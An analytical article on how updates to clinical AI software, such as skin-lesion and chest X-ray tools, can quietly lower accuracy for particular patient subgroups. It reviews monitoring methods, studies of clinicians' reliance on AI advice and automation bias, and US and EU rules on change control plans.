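Hospitals can share monitoring results without sharing patients' records. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues set up such a system at two NHS trusts (*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, 2026) and used stored chest X-rays to simulate monitoring two commercial products. CUSUM charts tracked how often each product reported each finding, after adjusting for patients' age and sex. At one trust, four findings triggered a signal although neither manufacturer had updated its software. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for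 the number of charts, so some of these signals may be due to chance. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, so the other trust's data for these charts were lost.

The study didn't measure how quickly the charts would detect a real fault, and the charts track the software's output, not whether it is correct. For the dermatologist, the new version would flag six fewer cancers a year among perhaps a thousand flagged lesions, so a chart of total flagged lesions would barely change.

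### Who can check what

A clinician working alone can't expect to establish a 10-point fall within a year, but she can detect a collapse within a few months if she records every confirmed case, its score and the software version. When the new version misses a case, she can send it in and ask for the old version's score. If the old version flagged the same image, the update changed the answer for that patient, although one such case doesn't show that the new version is worse for the whole lesion type. She can also ask for the kind of review that each of DERM's misses gets, in which a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert examines the images and the laboratory report.

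A department can do much more. It can keep an archive of confirmed cases from all its doctors. Before switching to a new version, it can run that version with the results hidden from doctors and have a dermatologist re-examine the lesions on which the old and new versions disagree. It can also follow up a random sample of lesions that both versions called benign, to estimate how many cancers both miss. If it keeps control charts, it should limit them to a few important subgroups and store the underlying data for years.

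The manufacturer usually has both versions and may have cases from every customer, so it can make the paired comparison before release. It needs cases that it did not use to choose the update. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, examined what happens when developers accept any change that improves the score on the data they used to select it. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Among accepted changes that had raised the score by half a point or less, the proportion was 38% to 64%.

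The manufacturer also has to choose the right test for each subgroup. A rule that blocks an update only when there is statistically significant harm is easiest to pass when the subgroup is small. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives the example of an update that lowers a group's score by 20 points when the developer can tolerate a loss of 5. If the measurement has a standard error of 10 points, the update passes this rule 56% of the time. It passes a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the loss is within the tolerance, less than 0.1% of the time. Correcting the first rule for many subgroups makes harm even harder to detect.

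Non-inferiority tests need many cases, and good updates will fail them if there are too few. If the old and new versions are equally sensitive to a lesion type but disagree on 10% of cases, a manufacturer needs about 250 confirmed cases of that type to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than 5 percentage points. The dermatologist would need more than four years to collect them. A company with 5,385 confirmed cancers could run the test for any type that makes up at least 5% of them, if it had stored the images and labelled the types.

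## Studies of how clinicians respond when an AI's errors change

The dermatologist may need more than a year of cases to confirm that the software's sensitivity has fallen by 10 points. Until then, the harm depends on how closely she follows its advice.

Each experiment on this question tests only part of it. In one, an AI adviser began to make different mistakes partway through, but the people it advised were not clinicians. In the others, clinicians received wrong advice, but from software they had not used for long.

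### A game in which the adviser changes

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people's decisions change when an AI adviser improves overall but starts to fail on different cases. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to play a game in which they judged whether objects of different shapes, colours and sizes were defective. An adviser called Marvin recommended answers, which at first were right 80% of the time.

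For each object, the player could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that always gave the correct one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing. At these rates, a player who accepted every answer would break even, so players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed.

Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could become good at inspecting objects. But the mistakes of the AI, called Marvin, followed a rule. For example, it might fail on objects that were both blue and square. Players saw the result after every object and could gradually work out the rule.

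After 75 of the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, Marvin's remaining mistakes were a subset of its old ones. For example, it might fail only on small blue squares. For others, Marvin started to fail on objects it used to get right. Until they learned the new rule, these players scored worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin. Players whose Marvin made no new mistakes scored better than they would have without an update. The added complexity of the new rule can't explain the difference, because both kinds of update replaced a rule about two features with a rule about three.

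The payments show how large the loss can be. Suppose Marvin fails on 20 of every 100 objects, and an update corrects all 20 but causes failures on 15 others.

| Version of Marvin | What the player does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings per 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Uses the button for the old failures | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New | Uses the button for the old failures | 65 | 15 | $0.20 |
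| New | Accepts everything | 85 | 15 | $1.00 |
| New | Uses the button for the new failures | 85 | 0 | $3.40 |

After the update, a player who keeps applying what she learned about the old Marvin earns less than one who accepts every answer. The update can raise a well-informed player's earnings by at most 20 cents per 100 objects, but it lowers the earnings of a player who doesn't notice it by $3. The loss is larger than the gain because accepting a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty, which Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes work.

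Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a particular user if the new version is still right in every case where that user trusted the old one and the old one was right. By this definition, the same update can be harmless to one doctor and dangerous to another. For example, a doctor who has always ignored the software's advice on pink lumps loses nothing when that advice gets worse.

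An updated model can easily get many cases wrong that the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in hospital using data from 200 patients, then retrained them on 5,000. After retraining, logistic regression kept only 40% of its earlier correct answers, and a small neural network kept 76%. Few real updates multiply the training data by 25, so most would probably lose fewer correct answers.

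Players of the game found out at once whether Marvin had been right, whereas the dermatologist may learn of a missed melanoma a year later or never, so she will probably take much longer to adjust. She may not even have time to adjust before the model is updated again. Ötles and colleagues mention that Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, updates its models of prostate cancer outcomes every year, and a doctor can hardly learn the weak points of one version from outcomes that take longer than that to appear. But the dermatologist can look at the lesion and disagree with the AI, while the players knew nothing about the objects except what they learned from Marvin's record.

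### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

A larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether clinicians do disagree. It recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, each clinician saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

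The clinicians assessed the first two patients without any AI output, and their judgements under this condition were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions for six more patients, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

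| Predictions shown | Change from the 73.0% baseline, without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Each clinician made nine judgements about the three patients with biased predictions, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake per clinician. The clinicians could see the X-ray and laboratory results when they made these judgements.

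Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps didn't mitigate the harm. The measured difference was 2.3 points in the heatmaps' favour, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have prevented more than half of the loss. Either way, the result is disappointing because the researchers had made the flaw obvious. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, that the team had expected participants to notice when a model was using only irrelevant parts of the X-ray and to stop relying on it.

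The biased model resembles an update with a subgroup regression, since it was wrong about a recognisable kind of patient. But The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted diagnoses that patients didn't have. The dermatologist's problem is false reassurance, which clinicians may be more or less willing to accept than a false diagnosis. The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and they usually treat patients rather than read X-rays, so specialists in reading X-rays might have done better.

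### Wrong advice about mammograms and skin lesions

The tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in radiologists with different amounts of experience. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), they asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system, and some of the suggestions were wrong. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, an article on a radiology news site, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

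| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still gave the wrong category in most cases.

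The last column can also be used to estimate how much of a regression would reach patients. A reader's accuracy on one kind of case is

reader's accuracy = (a × r) + ((1 − a) × w)

where a is the software's accuracy on those cases, r is the reader's accuracy when the software is right, and w is the reader's accuracy when it is wrong. If an update lowers a and the reader behaves as before, her own accuracy falls by the same amount multiplied by (r − w). In the first invented example, sensitivity for unpigmented melanomas fell by 30 points. Applying the mammography figures to a fall of that size gives a loss of 18 points for inexperienced readers, 17 for moderately experienced ones and 11 for very experienced ones.

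This evidence is a rough guide at best. Choosing a BI-RADS category is not the same as deciding whether to biopsy, and a radiologist who is off by one category may still manage the patient correctly. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read, in which case the differences would overstate the effect of the advice. With 27 radiologists in three groups, one or two unusual readers could noticeably change a group's result.

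Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied the same problem in dermatology. They compared several ways of presenting an AI's output to people diagnosing skin lesions, including a probability for each possible diagnosis and a set of similar images with known diagnoses. Good advice helped, and showing probabilities worked better than showing similar images. But *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) reports that faulty AI can mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts, who might be expected to overrule the software easily because they can judge a lesion by eye.

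### Are specialists better protected?

On a single case, a specialist is probably better protected from bad AI advice than a generalist. The mammography results suggest this, as do studies of how much clinicians gain from good advice. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that AI assistance raised generalists' sensitivity from 64.6% to 92.5%, but expert dermatologists' only from 84.2% to 86.3%. Experts had less room to improve, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because generalists achieved 79% of their possible improvement and experts only 13%. Clinicians whose decisions hardly change when the advice is good are presumably not relying on it much, so they would be less affected if it got worse.

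A test of PanDerm, a large model for skin images, had a similar pattern. According to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, the model's help raised accuracy by 17% for the least competent of 41 clinicians, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. With that help, the clinicians as a whole were right 80% of the time, compared with 81% for the model alone. On average, the clinicians added nothing to the model's accuracy. This would be expected if many of them simply followed the model, but it could also happen if they corrected some of its mistakes and overruled about as many of its right answers.

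However, even experts are only partly protected from an AI's errors. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that his team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected highly experienced ones. A specialist also sees far more of the affected patients. If the dermatologist treats 60 of these cancers a year and sensitivity falls by 10 points, the figure for very experienced readers implies about two extra mistakes a year. A family doctor who sees one such cancer a year would, using the figure for inexperienced readers, make an extra mistake about once in 17 years, which is too rarely to notice a pattern. Each patient would be safer with the specialist, but her practice would have more total harm than the family doctor's.

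Long experience with a program could also make a specialist slower to notice that an update has made it worse for her patients. Suppose a dermatologist has seen the old version flag 108 of 120 cancers (90%) over two years. She doesn't know about the update, and in the following year the new version flags 48 of 60 (80%). If she judges the program by its whole record, she will estimate 87% (156 of 180) and have little reason to worry, although two-thirds of those cases came from before the update. A colleague who started on the day of the update would estimate 80% from the same year's cases.

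None of the medical experiments measured this effect, since none gave clinicians years of experience with a model before it began to fail. The game comes closest, and the players who knew the old Marvin best had the most to lose. Expertise and earned trust probably both affect how real specialists respond, and which is stronger may depend on the type of case. An expert will often recognize a typical dark melanoma as dangerous even when the software gives it a low score. She is more likely to have come to depend on the software for lesions she finds hard to judge, where she is least able to catch its errors.

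Dermatologists also can't correct errors for patients they never see. When a family doctor uses the software to decide whom to refer, a false low score can prevent the referral. The family doctor then has to catch the error, and the evidence so far suggests that generalists are more likely than specialists to accept it.

### What doctors noticed when a chest X-ray product changed

In March 2021, Yongin Severance Hospital in South Korea replaced version 2 of Lunit's chest X-ray software with version 3. Four months later, researchers surveyed the hospital's doctors about their experience. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* reports that 123 of 194 doctors responded and 91, including 13 radiologists, completed the survey.

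When asked to choose between the two versions, 83% of clinicians and 85% of radiologists preferred version 3. They had good reason to, since it covered more kinds of finding and gave each its own score. Most clinicians preferred the old colour heatmap, while most radiologists preferred the new grey one. Users can see all of these differences on the screen.

On a scale from −50% to +50%, clinicians estimated that the software had improved the accuracy of their own readings by an average of 24%. The average estimate among radiologists was 28%. Nobody checked these estimates against diagnoses. They seem high compared with the gain of 3 to 4 points that Jabbour and colleagues measured with a good model, although the tasks were different and it's unclear what a point on the Korean scale means. The hospital had used the software since it opened, so there was no period without AI to compare with.

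The published questions about the two versions concern preference, not whether version 3 was better or worse than version 2 at finding nodules or any other condition that both versions cover. Doctors could hardly have answered that from memory anyway. A survey like this would probably have given the same favourable result even if version 3 had missed more nodules.

The doctors' reasons for using the software are more worrying. Three quarters said they consulted it to lower the risk of missing something, and only a fifth because its results were relatively accurate. More than a quarter said that checking it had become routine. A doctor who uses software to catch what she might miss relies on its sensitivity. If its sensitivity falls, it misses more cases, and those misses produce no alarm for her to question.

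In the survey, radiologists said they consulted the AI on 83% of the X-rays they used, compared with 46% for other clinicians, but the two groups reported almost equal trust in it (67% and 65%). Specialist training had not made these radiologists noticeably more sceptical, and because they used the software more, they encountered its mistakes more often. The survey included only thirteen radiologists, all at one hospital, too few to show whether this is typical.

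### Telling clinicians about an update

One remedy is to tell clinicians what has changed. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, an article about work by Bansal and colleagues, suggests that users will need explanations of how the model has changed when keeping an update compatible would lower accuracy too much.

Most research on explanations, including Jabbour and colleagues' work on heatmaps, concerns single predictions rather than updates. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes another example, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The last increase was not statistically significant. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated a common type of heatmap highly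 for understandability and trust. Clinicians can evidently like an explanation that does little to improve their accuracy, so asking them whether they found an update notice helpful would be a poor test of the notice.

A notice about an update also takes less work to use than a heatmap. To benefit from the heatmaps, clinicians had to interpret each image, realise that the highlighted area was irrelevant, and then discount a prediction they had already seen. A dermatologist who reads that the new version misses half of unpigmented melanomas, where the old one missed a fifth, knows what to do before she sees her next patient. Notices could therefore plausibly work better than the heatmaps did, but the heatmap results are not evidence for that.

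An update notice would be much more useful if it listed the kinds of cases the AI now gets wrong. In the game, a player who learns only that Marvin is now 85% accurate can at first do no better than accept everything, which earns $1.00 per 100 objects, while a player who learns which objects Marvin now gets wrong can earn $3.40. A supplier that announces only the rise in overall sensitivity leaves the dermatologist in the first player's position, or in a worse one if the announcement makes her trust low scores on pink lumps more than before.

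Even knowing only the date of the update would help the dermatologist somewhat. She could start a new count of the model's errors from that day, so that her two good years with the old version don't obscure the new version's misses.

Warnings can also do harm. In the invented example, the update improved accuracy on pigmented melanomas. A vague warning that accuracy may have changed for some lesions could lead doctors to discount the software for all lesions and lose that benefit. If suppliers send notices with every minor release, clinicians will probably stop reading them.

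### What a direct test would need

None of these studies shows a specialist missing more disease because the model she had learned to rely on was replaced. The claim that this happens is inferred from two findings, that clinicians often follow wrong advice and that people who have learned an adviser's weak points do worse when those weak points change. Both are reasonably well supported in their own settings, and I would be surprised if they did not combine in a clinic, but I am less sure how large the combined effect would be.

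These experiments could overstate or understate how often clinicians accept wrong advice. Participants in an online survey have no patient to worry about and may accept advice that they would question at work. But they also see wrong suggestions much more often than they would from good commercial software, and this could make them more cautious. *Man, Machine, or Both?*, a commentary on AI for examining skin lesions, adds that such studies use images of lesions that somebody has already selected, cropped and confirmed. In the clinic, the dermatologist also touches the lesion, asks how long it has been there and compares it with the patient's other moles, any of which could help her catch a mistake that she would miss on a screen.

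Researchers could test the claim without putting patients at risk. Over several weeks, dermatologists would review stored images with known diagnoses, alongside the old version's scores, until they had learned when to trust it. To imitate a clinic, the researchers would reveal most false alarms quickly but few of the missed cancers. They would then split the dermatologists into four groups. Three would switch to the new version, with one told nothing, one told only the new average accuracy, and one told which lesions it now gets wrong. The fourth would keep the old version, to show how much performance changes with practice alone.

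The study by Jabbour and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many clinicians a trial comparing two kinds of notice would need. It compared about 230 clinicians who saw heatmaps with about 230 who didn't, and estimated the difference to within 5 points either way. A trial with that precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 7 points. Recruiting that many dermatologists for each group would be difficult, but fewer would be needed if each read far more than three images with wrong advice.

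## Rules, regulatory filings and hospital surveys

Clinicians can adjust to an update only if someone has tested it on the kind of patient they treat and told them the result. Usually only the manufacturer can do both before release. American and European rules require manufacturers to control changes to their products, but leave them a lot of freedom over which subgroups to test and what to tell clinicians.

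### Change plans in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer usually has to apply to FDA again before making a change to an AI product that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it only has to document the change in its own records. FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the product. The manufacturer can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application.

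FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, it describes a plan in three parts and doesn't give blanket permission to replace a model without restriction. The same three parts appear in FDA's December 2024 edition, which explains them at length:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another camera.
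- The modification protocol says how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

FDA reviews the plan, but the manufacturer doesn't have to submit the results of each update. The manufacturer still produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to FDA, and keeps it on file. The plan should state that if an update misses a pass mark and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it will record the failure and not release the update.

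The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan can make its product illegal to sell, and FDA can have the product seized. A subgroup therefore has firm protection only if the plan includes a pass mark for it. If the plan for the dermatologist's program says only that overall sensitivity must not fall, the company could release the update in the first invented example even though it misses more unpigmented melanomas.

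FDA encourages manufacturers to think about subgroups. Its questions for them cover which high-risk subgroups need testing, which difficult cases to include, and whether to collect extra cases of particular disease subtypes. A company that took these questions seriously would probably test unpigmented melanomas separately. But in FDA's hypothetical example of skin-lesion software, a manufacturer extending the software to two more smartphones needs to show only that performance with the new cameras is statistically equivalent to the baseline. The example doesn't mention lesion types, although FDA warns that its examples are not complete plans.

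### Which old version to compare with

The FDA recommends comparing a new version with both the original product and the version just before it. Each comparison can miss a loss that the other would show.

Suppose a plan allows sensitivity for a subgroup to fall by up to 5 points. Four updates that each lower it by 4 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they would lower it by 16 points. A comparison with the original would stop the second update, when the total drop reached 8 points. Now suppose that version 2 raises sensitivity from 70% to 85% and version 3 lowers it back to 70%. Version 3 would pass a comparison with the original, but a doctor who had learned to rely on version 2 would be using a tool that is 15 points less sensitive.

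In FDA's example of a patient monitor, the pass mark for sensitivity is based only on the original product. A manufacturer that copied this example could release an update that undoes an earlier improvement and still passes.

### An update made under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for Fibresolve. The software helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only a chest CT scan, while version 2 also uses age, sex and the result of a breathing test. The researchers, some of whom work for the manufacturer, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, including 83 with IPF.

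Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients. Since version 2 classified six more patients correctly, it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and introduced two new ones.

The plan set a generous margin, allowing sensitivity to fall by up to 10 points. Version 2 could have lost 9 points and still been acceptable under the plan, even though it would have missed more than a fifth of the patients version 1 found.

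The plan also required the manufacturer to confirm before release that subgroups did no worse than with the previous version. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report no evidence of a loss, but they say their subgroup analyses are exploratory and can't support claims about particular subgroups. In a subgroup with eight IPF patients, one extra miss lowers sensitivity by 12.5 points, which is more than the whole margin. For patients whose breathing was well preserved, sensitivity was 11.8% with both versions.

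Patients who haven't had the breathing test are better protected because they still get version 1's answer. Siddappa and colleagues tried a similar remedy in emergency departments, and untested patients still lost places on the alert list. That can't happen with Fibresolve, which gives each patient a yes-or-no answer instead of ranking patients against one another.

### What plans say about telling users

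FDA recommends that the product's instructions say that the product has a change plan and that updates may alter its performance. After an update, the instructions should describe the change, the data behind it and the product's current performance. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will run the new version on earlier patients' data and tell users if the results would differ in a clinically meaningful way. If the manufacturer did this for the dermatologist's patients, she would get a list of the cases on which the two versions disagree.

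Brown and Szewczyk explain that, under the August 2025 edition, a new version or model needs a new unique device identifier. A hospital that stored this identifier with each result could later tell which version produced it.

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, looked at 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had one. Of these 43 plans, 74% included a way of notifying users. Among the plans that did, 70% used a change to the labelling or instructions, the most common method, and 30% used direct correspondence. So only about ten of the 794 devices had a plan to write to users, and a doctor who doesn't reread the instructions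 could miss most of the other notices.

Public summaries of the plans also leave out much of what a hospital would want to know. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, scored the summaries of 34 radiology products on how completely they covered FDA's recommendations. The average score was 5 out of 8, and scores ranged from 0 to 8. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how much drift would trigger retraining.

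FDA's records are also inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology products, its public database did not match the product's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the differences by hand.

### Updates in FDA's files

Because plans are rare, most public evidence about updates comes from new applications. Wu and colleagues examined 567 FDA authorisations of AI devices, the latest from July 2023. Most manufacturers use the 510(k) route, showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The researchers counted an authorisation as an update if the earlier product was also an AI device, came from the same manufacturer and had the same FDA product code.

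They identified 416 separate devices, of which 101 had been updated at least once. Only six reported retraining on new data, and only three of those gave any indication of how much data the manufacturer had used. The other 95 devices had these kinds of update, and some had more than one:

| Reported change | Devices |
|---|---|
| New or additional prediction task | 55 |
| Changes unrelated to the model or its use, such as the display | 37 |
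| Change to the model of an unspecified kind | 22 |
| New type of input | 21 |
| New model design | 13 |
| New group of patients | 5 |

The median time from the previous authorisation to an update was 17 months, and the shortest was three and a half. Many devices in the sample were too new to have had an update yet. After allowing for this, Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of devices receive an update within two years and 35% within seven. They estimated that 1.4% of devices are retrained within two years.

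These figures are minimums, because a manufacturer that retrains a model doesn't have to apply again if it judges that the effect is not significant. Such changes don't appear in the files. The 22 unspecified changes may also include some retraining. More than six of the 416 models may therefore have learned from new data.

The preprint on change plans has a newer but cruder count of repeat submissions. By April 2026, FDA's list had 1,080 radiology submissions for 870 devices, so about 210 were repeats. The abstract doesn't give the number that involved retraining.

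### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk AI, which includes most AI that a notified body must assess as a medical device. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices, so it is unclear how strictly notified bodies will interpret them.

Article 15(4) requires makers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would cover lesions recorded as harmless in the training data because a low score led doctors not to biopsy them. The article would not prevent a loss of accuracy caused simply by having too few unpigmented melanomas in the training data.

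Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the manufacturer defined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. This description resembles an American change plan, but the Act doesn't specify how detailed it has to be. A manufacturer might try to cover every future retraining with one sentence that sets a pass mark only for overall accuracy.

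Medical-device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification. It controls changes mainly through the manufacturer's quality system and the notified body's oversight, so an update could require a new assessment under one law but not the other.

The AI Act also requires the instructions for users to describe any changes to the system that were fixed in advance and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. Because a type of lesion is not a group of people, a manufacturer could publish results by age and sex and argue that it had no duty to report unpigmented melanomas separately.

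*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* proposes stronger safeguards for AI that reaches patients under early-access schemes. Manufacturers would decide in advance when an update needs new testing and when to return to the old version, and they would monitor subgroups after release. They do not currently have these duties.

In 2023, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, and its American and Canadian counterparts jointly published guiding principles for change plans. The principles call for changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. They aren't law, so they don't by themselves require a manufacturer to test a particular subgroup or notify a particular doctor.

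### What hospitals test for themselves

A hospital could make up for some of these gaps by testing each new version on its own patients. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health describes a study of the 2,425 US acute-care hospitals that answered the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey in 2023. MedTech Dive reports that, among those using predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% had evaluated them for bias.

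The figures for 2024 are higher. ASTP (2025), the American government office for health information technology, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. According to AHA's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025), 82% of those hospitals evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias and 79% monitored it after introducing it. Some of the increase may be real, but the 2023 figures count only evaluations that used the hospital's own data, and the 2024 figures may include others.

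Even the higher figures are weak evidence that hospitals test updates. A hospital can count as evaluating its AI without testing all of it, and ASTP reports that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models. A test before installation doesn't show how the next version will perform. The surveys are also limited to predictions from electronic records, such as which patients are likely to deteriorate, so they don't show whether anyone tests software that reads skin photographs.

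Responsibility within a hospital can also be unclear. Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This may mean that several of them check each model, or that each expects another to do it.

### Why misses rarely become incident reports

The FDA also collects reports of harm and device problems from manufacturers, hospitals and others in a public database, MAUDE. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* searched it for reports about AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Those devices include implants and other hardware as well as stand-alone software, so a total count of the reports would mix mechanical faults with wrong predictions.

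A missed melanoma is much less likely to reach such a database than a broken part. Someone has to discover the cancer, connect it with the software's earlier low score, and regard the miss as a fault worth reporting. That last step is difficult because users already expect the software to miss some cancers. If the manual lists a sensitivity of 90%, missing one cancer in ten is consistent with the manufacturer's claim.

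Suppose the dermatologist whose software misses 12 cancers a year instead of 6 learns of a quarter of them and reports a tenth of those. Her expected number of reports rises from 0.15 to 0.3 a year, so in most years she still reports nothing. Across 100 similar dermatologists, the total would rise from 15 to 30. A regulator might notice the increase, but the total could also rise because more clinics bought the product. To tell the difference, the regulator would need to know how many cancers each version of the software had assessed.

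In its guidance on change plans, FDA acknowledges part of the problem by asking how manufacturers will track misdiagnoses that don't meet the criteria for an adverse event, as well as adverse events for each update. A manufacturer that tracked both would have much better evidence than MAUDE contains, but the guidance doesn't require manufacturers to publish the results.

### Should regulators review more updates, or fewer?

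Those who want lighter review argue that current review keeps better software from patients. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked FDA to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review. The exemption would have applied to manufacturers that already had a clearance and accepted extra duties, including monitoring after release. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, the company's argument for the exemption, says that AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, while the country could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033.

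The company would benefit commercially from such a rule, but others share its concern about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients without well-designed change plans.

RSNA, the radiologists' society, objected that the proposed exemption for radiology AI devices would let entirely new products, built on new designs or data, reach clinics without review, as well as small changes. The FDA refused the request in April 2026. Its reasons, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after release. The last reason is persuasive because missed diagnoses are rarely reported.

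FDA review has not stopped new products from reaching the market. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* counts at least 255 radiology AI clearances in 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many improvements manufacturers postponed or never submitted.

Coleman (2025) takes a middle position in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a think-tank paper that would reserve extra surveillance for AI whose output is unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This would save effort, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same input between updates can still change abruptly at the next one. Whether the dermatologist's program qualifies depends on whether "unpredictable" includes the effects of updates.

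The length of a check matters a great deal in this dispute. In the first invented example, suppose that clinics using the program see 1,000 melanomas a year, 100 of them unpigmented, and that the update finds 60 more pigmented melanomas a year but misses 30 more unpigmented ones. Suppose also that clinics would use the update for 17 months, that a check always finds the loss, and that the manufacturer can repair it before the check ends. The table shows how many more melanomas clinics would find over those 17 months than with the old version.

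| | Released at once | After a one-month check | After a six-month check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update that harms unpigmented cases | 43 | 80 | 55 |
| Update with the same benefit and no such harm | 85 | 80 | 55 |

A six-month check on every update would find more melanomas on average only if at least about 70% of updates had this flaw. For a one-month check, the figure is about 12%. The case for checking is stronger if a missed unpigmented melanoma does more harm than a missed pigmented one, for example because doctors are less likely to catch it themselves. It is weaker if repairs are slow or the check often misses the loss of accuracy.

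A manufacturer with a labelled archive could probably run both versions on it in well under a month. Collecting enough unpigmented melanomas for that archive would take much longer, but the company could do this while the old version was still in use, without delaying the update.
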